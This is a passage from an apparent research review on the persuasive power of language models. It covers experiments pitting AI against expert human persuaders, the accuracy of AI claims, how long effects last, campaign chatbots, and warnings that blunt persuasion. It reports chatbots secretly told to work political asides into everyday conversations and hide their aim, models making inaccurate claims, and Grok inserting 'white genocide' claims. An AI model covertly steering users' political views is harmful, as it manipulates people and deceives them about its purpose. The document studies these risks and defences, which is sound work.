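Another reviewer objected to calling an effect "long-term" when the study followed it for only 30 days, and to comparing it with vaccines that protect people for decades. Maertens and colleagues replied that memory researchers call anything longer than a few seconds long-term, but they added a statement that psychological inoculation protects people less than a vaccine does and wears off faster. They also predicted that the effect would last for many months with more than five boosters, though no participant in their five experiments received more than one.

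## How persuasive are language models when tested?

A defence that fades within weeks may still be useful if the persuasion it guards against is weak or fades just as quickly. In the largest comparison with human experts, a conversation of about 15 minutes with a language model moved people's views by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, more than any group of humans did. About 2 of those points remained five to ten months later.

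### The standard experiment

Participants, usually people who take online surveys for money, rate how much they agree with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then have a text conversation with a model instructed to argue for the policy, and rate it again afterwards. A control group chats with a model about something unrelated, because people's answers may change when they answer the same question twice, or after they chat for ten minutes about any topic.

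Adjusting for each person's initial rating makes the estimate of the persuasive effect more precise, because ratings differ far more between people than a conversation changes them. If initial and final ratings correlate at 0.8, the adjustment removes 64 per cent (0.8²) of the variance in final ratings, so the experiment needs only about a third as many people for the same precision.

In the large UK test that Simon describes, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*) tested 19 models this way on 707 political issues. They report 76,977 participants, but Simon puts the number at just over 42,000, so their figure probably counts many people more than once. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted attitudes more than a written argument did. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted them by about 9 points, compared with 6.1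 for a 200-word message by the same model.

Training and instructions made a large difference. Using ten times more computing power in training was associated with an extra 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points because their developer used different methods in the later stages of training. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added only about 0.4 points. Of the eight strategies tested, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. It shifted attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers estimate that a model with every advantage would shift attitudes by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start.

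*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) is mainly about a field experiment, but it also includes a single open conversation of the usual kind. The conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, which is between small and medium by convention.

### AI against human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Three of the experiments were about ten UK policies. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All six were instructed to supply information, the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 test.

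The researchers found their best amateurs through a three-week elimination tournament with 1,154 entrants and 9,475 conversations. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies they expected to argue best and did eight hours of paid research. The most persuasive people in each of these groups could win up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

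These are the results in points on the 100-point scale:

| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

An essay in the Dutch replication of McGuire's experiment lowered undefended beliefs by 2.22 points on a 15-point scale, or about 16 points on a 100-point scale. An effect as large as the AI's 13 points has therefore been measured before. But the Dutch essays attacked beliefs that people had rarely heard questioned, while the AI argued about ordinary political issues.

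The coaching lasted eight hours. Debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not significant.

No individual human was more persuasive than the AI. The best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI. This estimate needs some caution because each debater held only about 18 conversations before the coaching, and the statistical method pulls individual scores towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 individual scores were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance if everyone were exactly as persuasive as the AI.

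The AI led on all ten policies. Its lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew a lot about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among people who knew little. By contrast, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven earlier studies, from 2023 to 2025, in which AI was on average about as persuasive as humans. Results differed widely between models and between conversations and single messages.

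### Slowing the AI down

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. To test whether speed and length explained the AI's success, the researchers added a version that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about as much as a debater. The restricted version's effect was 4.2 points smaller than that of the unrestricted AI, and the lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

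This is the most informative result in the study, because the researchers assigned the restriction at random. It shows that the AI's advantage depended on how much it could write in the time. Length and speed changed together, so the result can't show which mattered more. The slowed AI and the coached debaters were also slightly mismatched in total output. Conversations with the AI averaged 6.4 turns and those with the debaters 4.7, so the AI still wrote about a quarter more words.

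The rules of the chat probably widened the original gap. Human persuaders could not paste text or type while waiting for an answer. The ban on pasting kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but also stopped the debaters from sending arguments they had prepared. A campaign worker with a file of ready-made paragraphs could send far more than 54 words every minute and a half, but the experiment did not test how persuasive such a person would be compared with the AI.

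### Does the number of claims explain it?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think writing more makes the AI more persuasive because it lets the AI make more factual claims. They used an automated system to extract checkable claims from the messages and verify them by searching the web. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants' ratings are also consistent with this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, nearly twice as much as it lowered their ratings of how enjoyable it was or how well it understood them.

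The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 per cent, so they must have made four or five. The slowed AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. If persuasion rose in a straight line with the number of claims, from the coached debaters to the unrestricted AI, the slowed AI should have been almost 2 points ahead of the debaters, which is outside the confidence interval. Perhaps the debaters chose better facts or used them more effectively.

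Each extra claim also seems to add less persuasion than the one before. In the 2025 test, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, the AI's persuasive effect should have fallen by 7.5 points when it went from 37 claims to 12, but it fell by 4.2.

Other evidence conflicts with this account. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave seven models either a plain instruction to persuade Americans or the information instruction from the 2025 test, and found no overall difference in persuasion. For GPT-5, the information instruction nearly halved the effect, from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. They also had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but those that urged people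 to act, for example by calling a politician, were much more persuasive.

The causation in that last result may run the other way, because a model has more reason to suggest signing a petition to someone who is already being persuaded. Chen and colleagues also rated the prominence of evidence on a scale from 1 to 5 rather than counting claims, so a conversation with three well-sourced statistics might score as high as one with thirty. The results for GPT-5 are harder to dismiss. They suggest that an instruction that made one generation of models more persuasive may make a later model less so, and that anyone testing a new model should try several instructions.

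The two Hackenburg studies also don't show why a larger number of claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a person cares about, or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. An experiment that randomly varied the number of claims while holding the length and speed of replies constant could separate the effect of the number of claims from that of the amount of text.

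### Could people tell which claims were false?

In the 2025 test, the fact-checking system rated 81 per cent of the AI's claims as more accurate than inaccurate. But the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was given the information instruction, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of good ones.

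This suggests that the false claims are a by-product and do not themselves make the models more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried to test this by telling one model to use made-up information, and it did not become more persuasive. But the test was weak, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

False claims don't seem to make models less persuasive either. In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in the persuasive effect, while the total number of claims accounted for 89 per cent. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, likewise found that models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it.

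Participants hardly noticed when their partner's claims were inaccurate. After each conversation, they rated whether their partner had lied or made things up. The correlation between this rating and the actual share of inaccurate claims was 0.05, so inaccuracy explained about 0.25 per cent of the variation in the ratings. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity to false claims was close to zero. The term applies only loosely here, because they judged the partner as a whole, whereas participants in inoculation experiments rate individual headlines. People might do better if asked about one statement at a time.

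### From opinions to money

In persuasion research, as in inoculation research, what people tell researchers may differ from what they do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore ended with a test of donations. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, a professional canvasser, or a model that discussed a non-political topic. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

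Compared with the control chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts. The difference of 14.7 pence is well established (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The researchers also say the AI was more than three times as effective, but this ratio is less certain because the canvassers' own effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the difference is held at 14.7 pence, the ratio could be anywhere from about two to about eleven.

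It also costs people little to give away part of a pound they have just been given. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes a broader test, in which 14,779 UK adults talked to a model that tried to get them to support one of eight causes, for example by signing a real petition with their name and email address. The conversations had sizeable effects on behaviour. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say of this work that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to act. For the donation experiment, they therefore told the model to explain what each donation would achieve. A model's score on an attitude test may be a poor guide to whether it can get people to act.

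### How long does the effect last?

In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people, about 69 per cent of participants, rated their attitudes again. For half of them, at least ten months had passed. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared by the follow-up, about four and a half months after the conversations. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance.

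The AI's retained share was 14 per cent, with a plausible range of 3 to 26. The human persuaders' share was 5 per cent, but the data are too imprecise to show that it was really smaller. The AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans', which counts against the idea that AI persuasion is especially shallow. It might be expected to be shallow because long, rapid messages give people less chance to think of counterarguments, and attitudes that people adopt without much thought usually fade sooner.

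Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also argue that an effect that lasts for months can't be mere politeness towards the researchers. This is convincing for the 2 points that remained, but some of the 11 points that disappeared may have been politeness. If so, more than 14 per cent of the real persuasion lasted.

Shorter follow-ups are consistent with this. In the 2025 test, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If we treat the two studies as a single curve, the loss slows down: the effect first halved in about three weeks, then took about six months to halve again. At the initial rate, nothing measurable would have been left after ten months. However, the studies used different models and issues.

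The protection from the climate text described earlier faded at almost the same rate, with 38 per cent left after 29 days. But the AI experiments measured opinions on policies, while the inoculation experiments measured estimates of a scientific consensus or judgements of posts, so the similar rates don't show that AI persuasion and the defence against it are evenly matched. How much of an inoculation's effect remained also depended heavily on whether people took a test immediately afterwards, as everyone in the AI experiments did. Apart from the doubtful Instagram result, none of the inoculation experiments described earlier followed people for more than about three months, so there is no later figure to compare with the 14 per cent.

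The two shares also measure different things. The retained share for persuasion is how much of a past attack's effect remains, while the share for inoculation is how much of the original protection a person would still have if the attack came today. If someone talks to a persuasive chatbot three months after an inoculation, the protection needs to have lasted until then, regardless of how quickly the effect of the conversation fades afterwards.

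### Elections and campaign advertisements

Views of well-known politicians are harder to move than views on policies. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the United States, more than 2,300 people took part before the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained after a month. The effect came mainly from people who had favoured the other candidate. Science News reports shifts of about 10 points among such people in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants) before their 2025 elections.

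Vargiu and Nai compare the American result with an estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is loose because the American result measures ratings out of 100 rather than votes. The conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote, and mostly made them feel a little warmer towards a candidate they still opposed. Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This amounts to a forewarning, the first part of an inoculation. It did not prevent persuasion, but without an unwarned group, nobody can say whether it reduced the effect.

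Chen and colleagues directly compared conversations with language models to an advertisement. In August 2025 they asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should be able to pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Compared with an unrelated video, a conversation with one of four models raised the share in favour by 20.3 percentage points, and the advertisement, a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate, raised it by 13.5. These figures are changes in the share of people in favour, so they are not comparable with points on a 100-point attitude scale.

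For their other issue, a higher minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The researchers therefore used a result from an earlier study, in which an advertisement had moved opinion by 9.7 points. Reweighting this figure to match the new participants reduced it to 5.9, a large correction for samples that differed only slightly. The models moved opinion by 13.6 points, which is 7.7 points more than the advertisement with the correction and 3.9 more without it.

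A second experiment, in November 2025, had no advertisement group. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 (18.7 points), GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8) on people who disagreed with the model's position. The direct evidence that AI is more persuasive than advertisements therefore comes from one issue, one video and models that are now several generations old. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found no significant difference between an older model and human-made messages, so AI's lead appears to have grown as models improved.

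The comparison is also per exposure, and the exposures differed greatly in length and effort. In the typical conversation in August, the participant wrote 68 words and read 614 over seven turns. That takes several minutes of active attention, while the advertisement lasted a minute at most and required nothing of the viewer. The advertisement may well have been more persuasive per minute.

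## How much of that effect appears in ordinary use?

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a political issue with a model that was trying to change their minds. In daily life people mostly ask chatbots about other things, so anyone who wants to persuade them must first get the argument in front of them. Three political scientists tested how much this matters, using a chatbot that worked political arguments into everyday conversations for eight weeks. It moved opinions about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation did. (Prebunking videos also lost most of their laboratory effect on YouTube.)

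### The eight-week experiment

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla ran the experiment in the summer of 2026 and report it in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up for a chatbot service they had built. It worked much like a commercial one, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, for people who chose the advanced option, Claude Sonnet 5.

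For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do tasks such as planning a trip, to get them used to the service. Average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then divided 3,160 active users at random into three groups. The 1,422 people in the stealth group got a chatbot with secret instructions about universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. It argued against UBI with people who had supported it, and for UBI with people who had opposed it. The 1,106 controls used an unmodified chatbot. The other 632 people did too, but were due to have one openly persuasive conversation about UBI in the final survey. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

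The secret instructions told the chatbot to wait until a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation, and then to add one or two sentences supporting its side of the debate over UBI, at most once per conversation. If no opening came up, it was not to mention UBI. A second model checked each addition and deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced. The researchers chose UBI because many Americans probably have no firm view on it and because it relates to many everyday subjects.

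In the final survey, 2,566 people answered three questions about UBI, then had a short chat and answered the questions again. The chat was about UBI only for the third group, 514 of whom took the survey. The researchers measured the effect of the hidden asides before this chat and the effect of the open conversation after it:

| | Eight weeks of hidden asides | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
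| Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change on a yes-or-no item, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| "Trying to persuade me", compared with controls (SD) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| "Felt biased", compared with controls (SD) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The effect of the asides is only just statistically significant. Velez and colleagues used a preregistered one-sided test, and the 95 per cent interval starts at zero. In seven weekly surveys during the trial, which used one of the three questions, they found no significant effect in any week and no sign that it was growing.

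### Who heard the argument?

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to see at least one mention of UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They therefore gave all three groups an economics story in the daily news digest and suggested topics about money and the economy on the home page. By the end, 60 per cent of the stealth group had seen a mention. At the earlier pace, this would have taken another 11 weeks. On average, the chatbot mentioned UBI in just over two conversations per person, or about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

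The effect of 0.034 is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes the 40 per cent who never encountered a mention. If the secret instructions had no effect on those people, the average effect on everyone else was

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057.

That is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

Velez and colleagues made a stricter correction, which they had also registered in advance. Because some mentions were hedged, they counted only people to whom the chatbot had argued its assigned side. The secret instructions raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, which gives a corrected effect of 0.068, with an interval from 0 to 0.136. Even the top of that interval is well below 0.36. Missing exposure would explain the whole gap only if the share of the stealth group who heard the argument were about 9 per cent (0.034 / 0.36).

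### An aside compared with a conversation

The asides were also short. In a typical stealth conversation that mentioned UBI, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, against 212 in the open conversation. With just over two mentions per person, the average member of the stealth group read roughly 120 such words in eight weeks. If persuasion were proportional to the number of words, they would have produced an effect of about 0.20, six times what the researchers found. This calculation probably overestimates the expected effect, because many sentences in a conversation entirely about UBI make the case without naming it. But length alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

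The quality of the argument may matter too. The asides in favour of UBI often argued for it directly, while those against it were less frequent and tended to acknowledge its benefits before expressing doubt. The asides shifted people who had opposed UBI by 0.057 and people who had supported it by 0.022. The open conversation shifted supporters more than opponents, by 0.42 compared with 0.22. It was about four times as effective as the asides with opponents and 19 times with supporters. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that the overall ratio of ten to one depends on how well a model can slip a particular argument into a conversation.

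Another difference is that people answered the questions minutes after the open conversation, but many had read the asides days or weeks earlier. In an earlier test with GPT-4o, about 40 per cent of the effect of a conversation remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation about UBI faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the effect of the asides was so small. They therefore don't know how long the effect of their open conversation lasted.

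Among the 24 per cent of respondents who had a conversation suited to UBI within 24 hours of the final survey, the effect was 0.099, or 0.14 after the correction for exposure. The cause is more likely to be chance, or some difference between these people and the other respondents, than a short-lived effect of the asides. Over the whole trial, only about 11 per cent of suitable conversations included a mention of UBI, so most of these people had probably not read an aside that day. If a fifth of them had, and only recent asides counted, each aside would have needed an effect of about 0.5, larger than that of the open conversation.

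The researchers also argue that the asides had little effect on the people who received them, because hearing more of them made no difference. They used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings each person would offer. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. This is weak evidence, because the trial could not have detected the pattern the researchers were looking for. If every persuasive conversation had added the same amount, the effects in the two groups would have differed by about 0.03, and a comparison between groups of that size has a standard error of about 0.04.

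A side experiment shows more clearly that secrecy was not the main obstacle. During the first four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each of the 4,423 participants to one of two versions of the chatbot and paid them to discuss social media with it. One version secretly argued that social media is good for mental health, while the other gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open conversation about UBI. The true effect may be larger, since the balanced version also presented some of social media's benefits.

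Unlike with the asides, the participants in this hidden persuasion test were already discussing the subject, and the instructions went much further, telling the chatbot to make the full case for social media and not to volunteer any harms. The experiment can't show which difference mattered more. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine, when it was no longer significant. The effect on one belief lasted longer. Eight weeks later, people who had used the one-sided version were still about 0.1 standard deviations less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

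### From conversations to votes

A persuader can reach many people with a weak message or a few people with a strong one. Suppose that 5 per cent of an electorate had an open conversation like the one in the experiment, and that each conversation had the same effect of 21 points on a yes-or-no item. The overall shift would be

0.05 × 21 ≈ 1 percentage point.

This is about equal to the estimated effect of giving everyone hidden asides. If those people switched from no to yes, the gap between the two sides would change by 2 points, enough to decide a close vote.

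The example's assumptions favor the persuader. In the experiment, the model argued against the view that each person already held. If half of the people it reached already agreed with it, the overall shift would fall to half a point. The 21 points also come from a hypothetical ballot on a payment of $1,500 a month, in which the researchers counted neutral answers as votes against, so a supporter who became neutral counted as a changed vote. If the conversations took place a month before the election, more than half of the effect could fade by election day, and a rival campaign's chatbot might cancel much of the rest.

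It is also hard to get 5 per cent of people to discuss politics with an AI. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Science*, describes how Yale researchers tried to do so with Facebook advertisements that offered people a dollar. The advertisements reached 8,000 people, and 73 of them exchanged at least two rounds of messages with the AI.

Campaigns in the November 2026 US midterms tried to start such conversations by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number used chatbots that could hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters cared about and sometimes trying to change their minds. One candidate who used them, West Virginia Democrat Ace Parsi, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that someone was listening.

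When campaigns use AI chatbots to text voters, a person usually writes the first message and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*. Convos, a company that supplies these chatbots, worked with ten campaigns in 2025. By July 2026, it had signed about half of the 100 campaigns it was aiming for that year. Convos trains its models entirely on material such as a candidate's website and past remarks, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. In California and North Dakota, campaigns must tell voters in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant.

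Another supplier, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. It said that 5 to 10 per cent of recipients replied, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied exchanged ten or more texts. That means 0.5 to 2 per cent of recipients had a longer exchange, which fits the company's total if it counted only these as conversations. Tadepalli cites a less successful campaign, in which only 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied at all.

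Here is what these figures would mean if every conversation were as persuasive as the open one in the experiment:

| Way of starting a conversation | Share who took part | Shift among everyone contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical example | 5% | 1.05 points |
| Facebook advertisements offering a dollar | 0.9% | 0.19 points |
| Vector Political's texts, conversations per text sent | 0.8 to 1.2% | 0.17 to 0.25 points |
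| One campaign's texts, counting any reply | 1.7% | 0.36 points |

The last three estimates are probably too high. A reply may be a complaint or a request to stop, and people who enjoy talking to a candidate's chatbot may already support the candidate. Nobody has published a randomised trial of these campaign conversations, so their effect on voters is unknown.

People also occasionally bring up politics with ordinary chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5 per cent of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting. On their own service, 0.7 per cent of conversations during the eight weeks were about the midterms. But a small share of conversations can involve a large share of people. In the stealth group, UBI was mentioned in 3.4 per cent of conversations, and those mentions reached 60 per cent of participants.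 If each conversation had a 0.5 per cent chance of being about an election, about 39 per cent of people who held 100 conversations would discuss one. The real figure is probably lower, because political conversations are likely to be concentrated among people who follow politics closely, whose views tend to be the hardest to change.

### Do the tests overstate the danger?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk that AI poses to democracies. An open conversation was highly persuasive in their own sample too, so their conclusion does not depend on the results of those experiments being wrong. But the effect varied with the participants. In a pilot with 1,000 paid survey workers, an open conversation about UBI had an effect of 0.56 with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.36 among the voters in the main experiment.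 The voters had answered questions about UBI almost every week for months, which may have made their opinions firmer.

Simon likewise argues that persuading someone is easier than getting their attention. He cites an estimate that persuading a voter would cost a campaign $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Generating the text costs almost nothing, so most of the money must go on reaching people, which AI does not make much cheaper. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* reports the same concern from the researchers who ran the large UK test of 19 models. They think long, information-dense conversations may be both the most persuasive and the hardest to bring about in the real world.

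Tadepalli goes further and finds no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, and Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of this. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

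We can learn little about chatbot conversations from the midterm results, because AI-generated advertisements are not conversations and a four-point polling error can have many causes. Even if the campaign chatbots were as persuasive as the model in the experiment, the table suggests that they would have moved opinion by a few tenths of a point among the people they texted, which is too small a change to detect in polls or election results. If chatbots are very persuasive but few people talk to them about politics, we would therefore expect to see no effect. The influence operations also fit this explanation, since they failed to find an audience. They also predate the models that beat champion debaters.

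In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) agrees that AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals in the real world, but stresses how hard this is to know. Linch defines persuasion broadly enough to include building relationships, capturing attention and shaping what a whole society takes for granted. The UBI experiment tested little of this, because it lasted only eight weeks and its chatbot was allowed to raise UBI only once per conversation.

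The experiment also concerned a single policy, and some features of its design may have inflated the effect while others reduced it. Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which people should be easy to persuade, paid participants to keep using the chatbot and added features that encouraged them to discuss the economy. They would expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. But participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which served as a mild forewarning. The researchers also relied entirely on written instructions, while a company could train a model to be more persuasive, have it draw on biased sources or have it argue more forcefully whenever a user raised a political subject. On the yes-or-no item, the interval for the asides runs up to 3.7 points, so the experiment can't rule out an effect large enough to swing an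 election, even with the restrained instructions.

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball, which was easy to notice. A subtler attempt to persuade users would be harder to spot in any one conversation, but outsiders could still look for it by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers become more political.

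Velez and colleagues think the risk of losing customers would also discourage companies. Members of the stealth group were slightly more likely than controls to find the chatbot biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or continue using it (by 0.11 standard deviations in both cases). But during the eight weeks, they trusted it as much as the other participants did and sent about as many messages. The researchers were paying them to hold ten conversations a week, so the experiment doesn't show whether dissatisfied users would have left.

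## Can people be inoculated against an AI persuader?

Warning people about a chatbot before they talk to it can make it less persuasive. In three trials with about 6,850 participants in total, warnings that gave people a reason to expect one-sided arguments reduced attitude change by roughly a quarter to a half. None of these warnings included a refuted example, so they were only the first part of an inoculation. Researchers have tested treatments that add practice, but only in small trials.

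### A warning about political bias

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. One was that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed such a belief for three rounds with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

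Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message. Another quarter read that AI systems may still be biased despite their developers' efforts, without being told in which direction. The remaining half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party, so Republicans read about a left-wing skew and Democrats about a right-wing one. Half of this group also saw a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party, and read about Altman's political donations or statements.

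Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, a reduction in persuasion of 28 per cent (95 per cent interval 16 to 40). The version without the photograph and the details about Altman reduced persuasion by 23 per cent. The warning that did not specify a direction of bias had almost no effect, and the data rule out a reduction of more than about 17 per cent.

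Participants who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, but were no more dismissive. To measure how much each participant argued, DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant argued more. Each transcript was compared about 30 times, and the judgements were combined into a score, much as a chess rating is calculated from individual games. The finding fits McGuire's idea that a threat gives people a motive to defend a belief. It doesn't prove that arguing caused the resistance, since people who remain unconvinced also have more to argue about.

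In this trial, however, the model was correcting misconceptions, so the warning weakened accurate persuasion. Without a warning, 34.4 per cent of people gave up their misconception completely, compared with 22.1 per cent of those who read the strongest warning. The strongest warning also slightly lowered trust in AI chatbots in general (d = −0.10) and made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20).

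The strongest warning was itself one-sided. Republicans read that Altman had donated to help re-elect Joe Biden, while Democrats read about a donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Both statements were true, but each group read only the one that would make it suspicious.

### Which warnings work?

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) later tested warnings against models that argued about ordinary political issues. They ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. In the first, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 issues, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage. The warning was that language models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. Some participants in the second experiment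 also learned which side the model would take.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults each talk to GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies. The model followed the information instruction that had worked best in the large UK test of 19 models. A third of the participants saw no label, a third saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, and a third saw both the label and the model's instructions, which included the position it had to argue for, how to argue for it, and a requirement to hide its aim.

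The results of the three trials were:

| What people read before the conversation | Subject | Reduction in attitude change |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems may be biased | Economic misconceptions | 2% (n.s.) |
| The model leans towards the other party | Economic misconceptions | 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | Economic misconceptions | 28% |
| Models can be told to persuade | US political issues | 46% |
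| This is AI-generated | UK policies | None |
| The same, with the model's instructions | UK policies | About 50% |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

Warnings seem to work when they give people a reason to expect one-sided arguments, such as a partisan lean or an instruction to persuade. A general reminder that AI can be biased gives them little to act on. These trials used different subjects and models, so the wording may not be the only cause of the difference in results. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, naming the model's side made no detectable difference. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points out of 100, and the warning that named the side reduced it by 3.5.

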